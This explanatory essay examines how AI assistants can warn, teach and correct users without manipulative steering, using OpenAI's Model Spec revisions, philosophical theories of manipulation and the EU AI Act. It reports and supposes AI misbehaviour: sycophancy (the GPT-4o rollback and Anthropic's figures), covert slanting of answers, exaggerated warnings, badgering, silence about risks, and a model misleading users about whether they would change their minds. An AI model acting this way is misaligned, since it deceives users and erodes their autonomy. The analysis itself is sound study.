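# How an AI assistant can warn, teach and correct people without steering their beliefs

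## Why a ban on shaping beliefs collides with warning, teaching and correcting

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Their developers publish documents that describe how the assistants should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has included a rule against trying to change users' beliefs since its first such document in 2024. The rule responds to a reasonable worry that a persuasive program talking with hundreds of millions of people could shift opinion in a way no single adviser could. But much of the help people want from an assistant consists of changing what they believe.

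Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks for help with a hiking trip and mentions that they have been taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. Together the two drugs raise the risk of serious bleeding, particularly in the stomach. A good assistant would bring this up without being asked, so that the user comes to believe the combination is dangerous and acts on that belief, perhaps by calling a pharmacist. The assistant would be choosing a belief and trying to produce it in someone else to change their behaviour, which a ban on shaping beliefs seems to cover.

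Teaching and correcting raise the same difficulty. A student who thinks heavier objects fall faster asks for help with her physics homework, and the lesson fails unless it changes her belief. Another user believes NASA staged the Moon landings and mentions it while asking about something related. He has not asked for a correction and may resent one.

*Informing* means giving a person what they need to judge a matter, chosen for its accuracy and relevance to their question, whatever they then conclude. *Steering* means choosing what to say, omit or stress so that a person reaches a particular belief or choice that serves a further goal of the speaker's. A *target belief* is a conclusion that the speaker chose before weighing the evidence and wants the listener to reach. *Instrumental influence* is broader than steering and includes any change in belief that a speaker brings about as a means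 to some other result, such as an action, a sale or a higher rating.

The warfarin warning is instrumental influence on any reading, since it is meant to prevent a bleed. Whether it is also steering depends on how the assistant chose its words and whose end they serve. Suppose the user replies that their cardiologist has approved three days of ibuprofen. The assistant can add any information that is still relevant, such as the signs of internal bleeding, and leave the decision to the user. If it instead exaggerates the risk to stop the user from taking ibuprofen, it is steering. Many warnings between friends serve only the listener's own end of staying healthy, and no further end of the speaker. But a developer who trains an assistant to keep users healthy has given it that result to pursue, and it may keep pursuing it even when the user would gladly accept a small risk for pain relief.

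The student and the Moon-landing sceptic raise a different problem, because the assistant has its conclusion before the conversation starts. It still seems right to allow that conclusion rather than forbid it as a target belief, since physicists and historians weighed the evidence and the assistant is reporting what they concluded. But this defence depends heavily on the assistant being correct and being ready to show the evidence as well as the conclusion. The student's mistake also has some basis, since in air a hammer does land before a feather.

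### How OpenAI has rewritten its rule

OpenAI has revised the passages on belief in its Model Spec several times since the first draft of May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours and explained that the assistant should "aim to inform, not influence". The model was still meant to present facts that clashed with that aim, and then to acknowledge that users can believe whatever they want.

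In the accompanying example, a user says that the Earth is flat. In the reply that OpenAI marked as ideal, the assistant notes the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere and asks why the user brings it up. When the user insists, the ideal response is to acknowledge that everyone may have their own beliefs and say that the assistant doesn't want to persuade the user. In the reply that OpenAI marked as non-ideal, the assistant declines to agree and calls the flat Earth a misconception that contradicts well-established evidence.

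Telling a flat-Earther that everyone has a right to their beliefs probably does little harm, but saying the same to the warfarin user who insists that ibuprofen is perfectly safe could be dangerous. OpenAI attached a note asking for feedback on this principle in particular, because it raised questions about reinforcing misinformation and how to determine what is factual.

Two other examples in the same post fit badly with the rule. In one, a developer has set the assistant up as a maths tutor and told it to give hints rather than solutions. A student has to find the sides of a 40-square-metre garden whose length exceeds its width by 3 metres, and she tells the assistant to forget its instructions and solve the problem. In the ideal reply, the assistant still prompts her to write an equation first, withholding the one right answer (5 metres by 8) so that she will reach it herself. In the other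 example, a user feels dizzy on standing up. The ideal reply explains that a sudden fall in blood pressure typically causes this, suggests standing up slowly, and recommends a doctor if the dizziness is frequent or severe. OpenAI plainly wanted the assistant to change what people believe and do in cases like these, so it cannot have meant "don't try to change anyone's mind" literally.

The wording soon changed. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, described "avoiding steering users with an agenda" as part of a "careful balance" in helping people reach their own best decisions. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said the assistant must not steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering can include concealing relevant facts, emphasising selectively and refusing to engage with a topic. OpenAI also treats it as lying by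 omission to withhold facts that would materially change the user's understanding. The assistant may still persuade on request, for example by arguing the other side when a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind".

This rule is better than the 2024 one because it depends on the speaker's purpose and means rather than on whether someone's mind was changed. Under it, the warfarin warning is no longer suspect, but silence would be a problem, because an assistant that noticed the combination and kept planning the hike would be withholding a fact that changes how the user understands their own situation. OpenAI's broader commitments in the same document also address both concerns, ruling out the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation and promising ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information".

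The newer rule still leaves some hard terms undefined. Every short warning emphasises some facts over others, and two sentences on bleeding will leave out how well ibuprofen works on a sore knee. "Materially" needs a standard, and decades of medical consent law have gone into trying to supply one. "An agenda of its own" may be the hardest to define. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. But the user's benefit is a purpose too. An assistant could serve it by telling the warfarin user only the true things that will frighten them, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as an agenda of the assistant's own.

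In the March post, OpenAI also explains how far a user can set the rule aside. The assistant can adapt its tone and style to hints in the conversation, but it should relax truthfulness and objectivity only on an explicit instruction, because that keeps the change of factual stance visible. So the Moon-landing sceptic can ask for and get the strongest case that NASA faked the landings, but his evident belief alone should not change what the assistant presents as fact. An August 2026 update addressed his situation more directly by clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

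OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the newest version, dated 29 October 2026, which is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compares the August and October texts and shows that "Seek the truth together", the heading under which OpenAI had placed its language on steering in February 2025, is no longer at the top level. Objectivity is still the default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer that they want one merely from a guess about what they would like to hear.

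More of the new material concerns decisions than beliefs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it may not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. This gives roughly the right result for the warfarin user, who hears about the bleeding risk from the assistant and then decides what to do about it.

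日本時事新聞 describes OpenAI's own example, in which a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Placing the order straight away or flatly refusing would violate the Spec. To comply, the assistant should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Elsewhere in the new text, OpenAI tells the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. If a request conflicts with a skill the user has said they want to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing the work over and doing it together. This guidance covers much of the physics student's case.

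Mowshowitz finds the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, and his main complaint is that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach anything about difficult cases. The lava cake is arguably one of them, since a friendly question is clearly enough when only a dessert is at stake. But asking the warfarin user whether they are combining the two drugs on purpose would not give them the one fact they need.

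### Pushing and holding back

An assistant can go wrong by pushing a conclusion on someone harder than the evidence or the request warrants. It can also go wrong in the opposite direction by holding back, which includes staying silent, hedging until it says nothing definite, and flattering the person.

| Case | Pushing | Holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin and ibuprofen | Overstates the danger, or won't discuss the hike until the user promises to stop | Plans the hike and never mentions the ibuprofen, or offers only a vague line about consulting a professional |
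| Falling objects | Announces the answer and presses the student to agree | Praises her reasoning and moves on |
| Moon landings | Keeps returning to the subject after the user has heard the evidence and dropped it | Calls it a matter of opinion, or plays along |

OpenAI's documents contain examples of each. In one example from its March 2026 post, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI marks as a violation the reply that opens with ethical questions for the user to consider. Flattery has embarrassed the company more publicly. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, meaning that it put agreeing with users and flattering them ahead of accuracy. The company attributed this to the unintended side effects that good qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have.

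The problem has continued since that update. In May 2026 Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, quoted figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Among conversations in which people sought personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. It described these two subjects as exceptions, so the figures don't represent Claude's behaviour in general. They do suggest that flattery is more common where people care most about the answer and no one can easily check it. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* shows that OpenAI also changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT for its free and cheapest tiers, on the same day as the latest Spec, to cut "overly flattering language".

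Users are more likely to notice when an assistant pushes its views than when it holds back something they need. Someone who gets a sermon with their business plan can see it and complain. The warfarin user who gets a hiking itinerary without a warning doesn't know anything is missing, and may well give the conversation a high rating. A developer who relies on complaints and ratings will therefore tend to hear about the pushing and miss much of the holding back. The obvious fix for either failure also makes the other worse. For example, a model told to stop lecturing may drop warnings along with the sermons.

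### Why scale and repeated use raise the stakes

Human advisers also press some points and hold back on others, and people have mostly tolerated it. A pharmacist who forgets to ask about painkillers endangers the customers of one shop, and the pharmacist down the road probably forgets other things. An AI assistant has the same habits with all its users. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025 and conceded that a single default could not suit all of them. If, for illustration, one in ten thousand of those users mentioned a dangerous drug combination each week and the assistant missed it one time in fifty, 1,000 of those 50,000 people would go without a warning every week because of the same fault.

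An assistant that pushes people toward a belief also does so at scale. A slight, consistent bias in how it describes a tax or a historical event reaches everyone who asks about it, and experiments have found that conversations with AI can change beliefs. People can turn to competing assistants, but a handful of assistants offers far less variety than thousands of teachers and pharmacists who make mistakes independently.

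Repeated use adds a second problem. A person might see a pharmacist four times a year but open an assistant four times a day, so a slant too small to notice in one answer can add up. Memory of earlier conversations makes this harder to handle. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the October 2026 Spec, the model should carry over preferences and corrections from past conversations, while keeping what the user said separate from what the model inferred. After a year of this, an assistant that has learned what pleases the Moon-landing sceptic could begin to slant its answers about NASA, then about vaccines or elections, without his ever asking for it. The rule against inferring which perspective a user wants is probably most useful in cases like this.

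The assistant also tends to know less than a human adviser would. A pharmacist can look up the prescription record, but the assistant may have only a passing mention of a knee, and OpenAI acknowledges that it rarely knows the user's full situation. With so little information, the assistant may warn everyone about everything, or may just as easily assume that a doctor has already dealt with the problem. One advantage of scale is that a developer who finds the fault can fix it for all users in one update, which no one can do for a whole profession.

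### What a designer has to decide

The designer must first decide which kinds of influence the rule forbids, because every later step depends on that choice. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and the definition matters because a ban on all instrumental influence would forbid the warfarin warning as well as the sales pitch. The designer must then turn the rule into an objective that a training process can score. If a careless objective deducts points whenever a user's belief changes, the model can avoid the loss by saying nothing useful.

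Even a sound objective doesn't settle how the assistant should behave in each kind of conversation. The warfarin user quickly needs a fact they didn't ask for. The student asked for an answer but may learn more if the assistant delays giving it. The Moon-landing sceptic wanted no evidence, so the designer must decide how much the assistant should offer and when it should drop the subject.

Training a model to follow these rules is a separate problem from writing them. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and gives several reasons why its models fall short of it. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the opposite, and it never covers every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. An assistant might learn to mention drug interactions because graders reward caution,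 and then give every user too many warnings.

Alongside its March post, OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's assertions as possible. Steering is hard to catch this way, because a reply can steer by selective emphasis even if every sentence in it is true. A tester who reads only that reply may find nothing wrong, and has to compare it with what the same model writes when the interests at stake are reversed.

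## Choosing which kinds of influence to forbid

Philosophers have argued for decades about what separates manipulation from honest influence, and a designer can treat each of their answers as a draft rule for an assistant. They mostly agree that coercion, such as a threat of violence, is a different wrong from manipulation. They also mostly agree that *rational persuasion*, which means trying to change a belief by offering reasons and evidence that the person can assess, is usually fine. The hard cases are kinds of influence that fall between the two. A man who dresses up for a job interview isn't threatening anyone, and his suit is poor evidence of what he will be like at work, but few people would call him a manipulator. A rule that allowed only rational persuasion would therefore forbid too much.

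Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that a definition of manipulation can succeed by covering every case and nothing else, or by working well in practice. For a designer, working well in practice includes whether anyone can check it. The designer may also want a stricter rule for an assistant than we apply to each other. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, notes that we tolerate a car maker that advertises its own safety award and leaves out a rival's more credible one, partly because buyers expect such omissions and adjust for them. People who trust an assistant the way drivers trust a navigation app don't make that adjustment.

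### Influence that bypasses reason or stays hidden

Manipulation is often described as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning, but a rule based on a literal reading of that description would forbid very little of what an assistant does, because users read and think about its sentences. Subliminal advertising would break such a rule if it worked as well as people imagine, because viewers would buy a Coke without ever having considered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging and exaggerating an option's advantages, and none of them bypasses deliberation completely.

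A looser version, covering any influence that doesn't run through conscious reasoning, forbids far too much. It would rule out graphic pictures of the damage smoking does. Klenk adds that it would rule out ordinary testimony, since people usually accept what a credible source tells them without deliberating about it. Most people use an assistant this way. The warfarin user reads a two-sentence warning and rings a pharmacist without reasoning about blood clotting, and the student takes the right answer on trust. The strict version forbids too little. It would allow an exaggerated warning, because the user still deliberates about it, though with bad information. Neither version would stop an assistant from badgering the Moon-landing sceptic with argument after argument.

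Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more usable rule in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way the person isn't conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". This covers an assistant that slowly slants its answers about NASA to please the sceptic. It also covers *selective emphasis*, which means choosing or ordering true statements to favour one conclusion, because readers can't see what a writer left out.

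But plenty of manipulation happens in the open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and a house buyer may know why the estate agent has baked cookies. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defends covertness as a likely requirement, arguing that people who know about the influence are open to persuasion if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. That seems wrong about nagging, since the parent is free to say no. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation ends once the victim can see it, the natural remedy is to teach victims to spot it, when regulating the manipulator would be fairer.

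A designer would also have to say what must not stay hidden. If it is how the message was produced, then any unlabelled AI text is manipulative, including a good warning about ibuprofen. If it is the intended result, the rule would forbid some good tutoring. Suppose a student thinks heavier things fall faster, and the assistant uses Galileo's thought experiment and asks her what would happen if she tied a light stone to a heavy one. On her theory the light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair should fall faster because it weighs more than either stone. The assistant knows its question will lead her to this contradiction and doesn't tell her. The rule would forbid that, but would permit an assistant that openly tells the Moon-landing sceptic it will keep raising the subject until he gives in.

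### Tricks and pressure

In 1996 Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and groundless suspicions.

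Because the rule accounts for attention, it describes selective emphasis unusually well. An assistant that tells the warfarin user three stories about fatal bleeds, all of them true, produces more fear than the risk justifies. The rule also gives the right answer in the other two cases. It allows the assistant to teach the student, because that removes a mistake, and forbids playing along with the Moon-landing sceptic, because that reinforces one.

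Those two cases are easy because the facts are settled. Philosophers disagree about whether the target's state has to be faulty in fact, or only in the manipulator's opinion, for influence to count as manipulation. Both options cause problems for an assistant. A rule based on the manipulator's opinion would allow a model with a sincere bias to mislead people. If the state has to be faulty in fact, evaluators need to know the facts, and on a question about tax policy they may be as divided as everyone else.

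Other philosophers have focused on pressure, because nagging and emotional blackmail don't obviously trick anybody. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him. A rule against pressure covers this physician, as well as an assistant that won't discuss the hike until the user promises to stop taking ibuprofen, or that brings up the Moon landings again after the user has dropped them. Evaluators can often see pressure in a transcript, so this is probably the easiest rule to check. But the rule doesn't cover a falsehood told in a calm, friendly way, and most of its defenders meant it to cover only some kinds of manipulation.

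In 2025 Noggle tried to unite the two ideas. On his "mistake account", pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is a mistake too. This may be true of some people who give in to nagging, but a parent who buys the phone to get a quiet evening could be making a sensible trade.

One alternative to a single definition is to list every kind of manipulation. In 2021, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind counted an AI agent's influence as manipulation if it benefited the agent and worked by bypassing deliberation, instilling a faulty mental state or applying pressure. They acknowledged that this might be too broad. Klenk objects that such a list combines the false alarms of all its items, and that the items need different remedies, since a disclaimer can expose a hidden influence but does nothing about pressure. A program also can't simply scan for the items,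 because a sentence like "You promised to give it to me!" might be a guilt trip or an innocent reminder.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition. It counts output as manipulative only if the output exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, and is also likely to degrade the user's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues still find manipulation hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice, as when a fitness coach cites sound health research and also shames the client's body. Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work, and the AI-safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Steven Byrnes doubt that there is a line between manipulation and rational persuasion.

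### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that influence is manipulative when it aims at some effect and the speaker didn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the person. He first called this carelessness and later indifference, because manipulators can plan carefully without minding whether their target sees any good reasons. For example, a fraudster who texts a parent while posing as their child in distress uses whatever method gets the money, and may have no special wish to deceive.

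Suppose two assistants send the warfarin user the same message. One chose it because it explains why the combination is risky, and the other uses it because its developer tested forty versions and kept the one after which the most users stopped taking ibuprofen. On this view only the second assistant manipulates, even if the message is accurate. Some people will find that harsh, since health authorities presumably choose photographs for cigarette packets because they work, and most of us are glad of it. Klenk leaves open whether a health benefit could outweigh the wrong in cases like this.

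The rule works well for the student. She can't tell where the question about the tied stones is leading, but a good tutor asks it because it lets her see the reason for herself. Many philosophers of education distinguish teaching from indoctrination in roughly this way. The rule also protects the Moon-landing sceptic, since the assistant may show him the evidence but may not choose its arguments by how often they made earlier sceptics give up.

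To apply the rule, an evaluator has to know why a model wrote what it did. Klenk suggests working out what the system would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this particular user, then treating any difference from the actual output as a sign of indifference. He grants that someone still has to specify what revealing reasons involves. He also warns that every language model might fail his criterion, since a program that predicts text may be indifferent to reasons in everything it writes.

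Marcia Baron's work suggests another gap in these rules. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how we influence others, and she puts people who hold back useful advice or let someone drive home drunk at the opposite extreme. An assistant that plans the hike and never mentions the ibuprofen is close to that extreme, but it doesn't obviously break any of the rules so far.

### Whether a machine can manipulate without intending to

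Many of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions, and researchers disagree about whether language models have any. Carroll and colleagues instead chose four features of AI systems that researchers could measure: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so increases its reward in training. For example, a recommender system that gets more reward when its users are predictable has an incentive to make them predictable. An incentive isn't enough to show intent, because the system may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. One test they discuss is whether the system had alternatives and chose an action at least as good as any of them, judged by its own goals and model of the world.

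Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Under one definition of harm, an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it.

All four are hard to measure. Researchers can't easily determine how a language model represents the world, and asking users whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm also requires a baseline, and comparing people with their earlier selves would count learning as harm, since people change their minds all the time without AI, often for the better.

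Carroll and colleagues don't commit to one combination of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and the choice matters. A ban based on incentive alone would forbid teaching. They mention systems that choose the order of maths exercises, which have an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless if they ignored it. If a ban required all four, an assistant could badger the Moon-landing sceptic as long as it did so openly. In the warfarin case, training an assistant to protect users' health gives it an incentive, and perhaps something like an intent, to influence them, whether it warns them honestly or frightens them. Only covertness and harm can distinguish an honest warning from a frightening exaggeration, and the exaggeration may do the user no harm, which would leave only covertness.

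The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several positions on whether machines can manipulate people if manipulation requires intent. Philosophers can drop the requirement, keep it and conclude that machines don't manipulate, or say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. They can also blame designers who took too little care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) explores this last option and suggests that a designer's intention, or harm the designer could have foreseen, might substitute for the machine's own intent. That substitution is harder to make when a deep-learning system acts independently of its designers.

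Human cases cast doubt on the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Manne argues that Joan is manipulating them without consciously meaning to. Software can manipulate people with even less intention. If a shop owner lets a program test page designs and keep whatever sells, it may settle on a design that tricks customers without anyone having chosen to trick them.

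A designer can probably leave the dispute unresolved. A rule for an assistant's conduct doesn't have to assign blame, so it can refer to what training rewarded or to the effects on users. Tarsney prefers to look at the effects, and he distrusts even talk of machines acting "as if" they had aims. A system's behaviour may fit no coherent set of aims and still push people consistently in one direction.

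### What makes influence legitimate

Other philosophers have asked what entitles one person to change another's mind. Richard Moran argued in 2005 that telling someone a fact is different from giving them evidence of it. A neighbour who tells you that the bridge is out gives you an assurance. She openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and this is part of your reason for believing her. If she instead leaves a photograph of the broken bridge on your doorstep, you may reach the same belief, but she hasn't taken responsibility for its truth.

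As a rule for assistants, this would require stating openly what the user is supposed to believe and vouching for it. The rule would allow a plain warning or a direct correction to the Moon-landing sceptic. It would forbid a string of true stories about fatal bleeds, because the assistant never vouches for the conclusion it is leading the user towards. It would also forbid the tied stones, which seems wrong, since a student who has seen the reason for herself no longer needs anyone's word. It is also unclear whose assurance the user gets. A program can't be embarrassed or lose its licence, so the assurance is presumably the developer's, but developers tell users to check important answers.

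Neil Levy defends *nudges*, small changes in how someone presents a choice, which many critics regard as manipulative. In 2019 he argued that nudges often give people reasons. Employees can sensibly take their employer's default pension plan as a recommendation, and a patient can infer a similar recommendation when a surgeon says that 90% survive an operation instead of saying that 10% die. An assistant's emphasis carries information in the same way. Putting a warning at the top of the reply implies that the warning matters more than the itinerary, which is true in the warfarin case. An assistant can also show the student which step of a problem deserves thought by asking about that step first.

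Levy's argument depends on the adviser being trustworthy, and it doesn't excuse every kind of emphasis. Defenders of nudges often add that some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this doesn't make all framing acceptable. A commuter on a packed train can't help bumping into people, but still has no right to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

Alvin Goldman and Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij go further and defend keeping information from people so that they will judge better. Goldman called this *epistemic paternalism* in 1991. His main example is the courtroom, where judges keep certain evidence, such as a defendant's past crimes, from jurors who might give it too much weight. Ahlstrom-Vij defended the idea in 2013, roughly on the conditions that interference is justified only if the evidence makes it very likely that the people affected will judge better,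 and only if the other relevant reasons don't count against interfering.

An assistant that followed this view might hide the most persuasive hoax photographs from the Moon-landing sceptic, or play down how well ibuprofen works. It might also keep the hammer and feather from the student until she had accepted the general rule. Tarsney rejects such paternalism for AI, at least for the foreseeable future. He gives the example of a system that conceals evidence of vaccine side effects so that people will believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. In practice, the developer or a regulator would have to decide which beliefs are rational. Courts are also a poor model for an assistant, because the rules of evidence are public, lawyers can argue over them and a higher court can overrule the judge, whereas a user may never learn what an assistant left out.

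George Tsai has almost the opposite worry. He argued in 2014 that even good reasons, honestly given, can be paternalistic. This happens when a speaker offers them out of distrust in the other person's ability to find or weigh reasons, conveys that distrust, and crowds out the person's chance to think the matter through. The Moon-landing sceptic could fairly complain of this if the assistant gave him a fourth sound argument after he had changed the subject. So could a student whose tutor explains each step before she has tried it. A designer therefore needs a separate rule about when to stop arguing or explaining, because a rule against tricks would not cover either case.

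If Tsai's point were treated as a ban, though, it could rule out the first warning about ibuprofen, which the assistant gives because the user may not have noticed the risk. His complaint is stronger when the assistant keeps arguing after the user has mentioned the cardiologist.

### Whether the user would keep the belief

Tarsney's own test depends only on how a statement affects the listener, whatever the speaker believes or intends. Under what he calls *semi-ideal conditions*, a person has seen all the publicly available information relevant to a question and has had enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move the person's belief further from the one they would endorse under those conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choice. A statement can therefore be deceptive without being false, as in his example of a politician who says that some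 people may have to pay more tax, knowing that everyone will.

Suppose the warfarin user thinks three days of ibuprofen carries no risk of a serious bleed, but would put the risk at 2% after reading everything. (These figures are invented.) A warning that raises their estimate to 3% brings them closer to the informed figure. A warning that raises it to 30% is deceptive, because it leaves them 28 points from that figure instead of 2.

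But the result depends on which question the evaluator asks. Suppose the evaluator asks whether the combination is dangerous at all, and the user is 10% sure that it is but would be 80% sure with full information. An exaggerated warning that leaves them 99% sure now counts as an improvement, because it moves them from 70 percentage points away from the informed belief to 19. For more general cases, Tarsney suggests Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. The warning also counts as an improvement when the gap from the informed belief is measured this way. An evaluator should therefore ask users how large they think a risk is, as well as whether it exists.

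Hints that leave the student puzzled for ten minutes pass the test easily, because they still lead her towards what she would conclude with time and information. The Moon-landing sceptic is the hard case. Tarsney assumes only that the person has seen the records and had time to think. He deliberately doesn't assume that they reason well, since someone else would have to judge that. A committed sceptic might read everything NASA has published and still think the landings were fake. If he would, the test counts an accurate correction as deceptive if it works, and allows playing along. An evaluator could average over many sceptics, some of whom would surely change their minds, but the test would then no longer depend on what this particular user would believe.

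It would also take a lot of work. Evaluators would need to record many people's beliefs on many questions before they read the assistant's answers, after they read them, and again after something close to semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates this would take thousands of hours for a single model and concludes that it isn't realistic at scale. He would instead train other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add context to them. Owain Evans and colleagues had suggested an easier check, in which users ask the model whether they would change their minds after a day of their own research. Tarsney likes the idea but points out that users may not think to ask, and that a capable model could discourage them from asking or give a misleading answer.

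### A ban already in law

The European Union's AI Act contains a ban of this kind. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

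These conditions combine bypassing, trickery and harm, but the article doesn't define manipulation. While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* to define it by incentives, intent and covertness, three of the factors that Carroll and colleagues describe. Franklin and colleagues recognised that guilt trips are a problem for the covertness criterion, because they can manipulate people openly.

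The European Commission published guidelines on prohibited AI practices in February 2025. Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that they aren't binding. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a distortion of behaviour must go beyond "lawful persuasion" to fall under the ban. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes lawful persuasion as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. The law firm Wiggin also lists the degree of transparency among the factors that decide whether a system falls under the ban.

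Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm, and suggests that manipulation for the user's benefit might therefore be legal. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "objective, or the effect" in the article. The legislators also wrote in recital 29 of the Act that an intention to cause significant harm isn't necessary if such harm results. The conclusion may still be roughly right, because an exaggerated warning that protects a patient will seldom do them significant harm.

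The ban probably does not cover any of the three running cases. An assistant that bullies a student into the right answer or pesters a sceptic about the Moon is unlikely to cause them significant harm. Staying silent about the ibuprofen could be far more harmful, but it is hard to call silence a technique. The article makes sense as a minimum for the worst products, but it gives little guidance on how an assistant should word an answer.

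The prohibition has applied since February 2025. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, delays some of the Act's other requirements and expands its restrictions on harmful uses (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). The resulting ban on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, and on child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to manipulation under Article 5.

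### Setting the rules against the cases

No single rule sorts the three cases correctly, and the more promising ones are hard to check. Klenk's rule comes closest to capturing what is wrong with steering, because it depends on why the assistant chose its words. A designer could reasonably adopt it as the main prohibition and add a separate rule against pressure, which graders can observe directly. Tarsney's test takes too much work for routine use, but it could work on small samples to find out whether answers that look fine are misleading people. Another rule has to require the assistant to mention the ibuprofen, because all of these rules restrict what an assistant does to people's beliefs, and staying silent does very little to them.

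| What the rule forbids | Good conduct it would also forbid | Bad conduct it would still allow | What an evaluator has to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | None in these cases | An inflated warning; badgering the sceptic | Whether the user deliberated at all |
| Bypassing reason, read loosely | A short warning or a physics answer that the user takes on trust | Badgering the sceptic with arguments | How the user came to the belief |
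| Hidden influence | The question about the tied stones | Openly badgering the sceptic | What the user knows or could easily find out |
| Inducing mistakes | Little, if the evaluator has the facts right | Refusing to plan the hike until the user gives in | The true answer, and the user's beliefs, feelings and attention |
| Pressure | Little | A calm exaggeration; playing along with the sceptic | What it costs the user to disagree |
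| Carelessness about revealing reasons | An accurate warning that the developer chose because it worked | Silence about the ibuprofen | Why the model chose these words |
| Any incentive to change beliefs | Teaching the student; warning the user | Bad habits that training never rewarded | What training rewards |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm together | Little | Open badgering; an inflated warning that does no harm | Training rewards, the model's planning, the user's awareness and a baseline for harm |
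| Leading users to a conclusion without vouching for it | The question about the tied stones | Repeating a sincere claim to a sceptic who has moved on | Whether the reply states its conclusion, and who answers for it |
| Emphasis out of proportion to importance | Little | A fourth sound argument to the sceptic | How much each fact matters to this user |
| Withholding facts, unless users then judge better | None in these cases | Hiding hoax photographs from the sceptic | What the assistant left out, and whether users became more accurate |
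| Giving reasons out of distrust | The first warning about ibuprofen | A friendly falsehood | What the user has already considered, and when the reasons arrive |
| Moving users away from their informed belief | Correcting a sceptic whom no evidence would move | An inflated warning, if the question is only whether a danger exists | Beliefs before, after and with full information |
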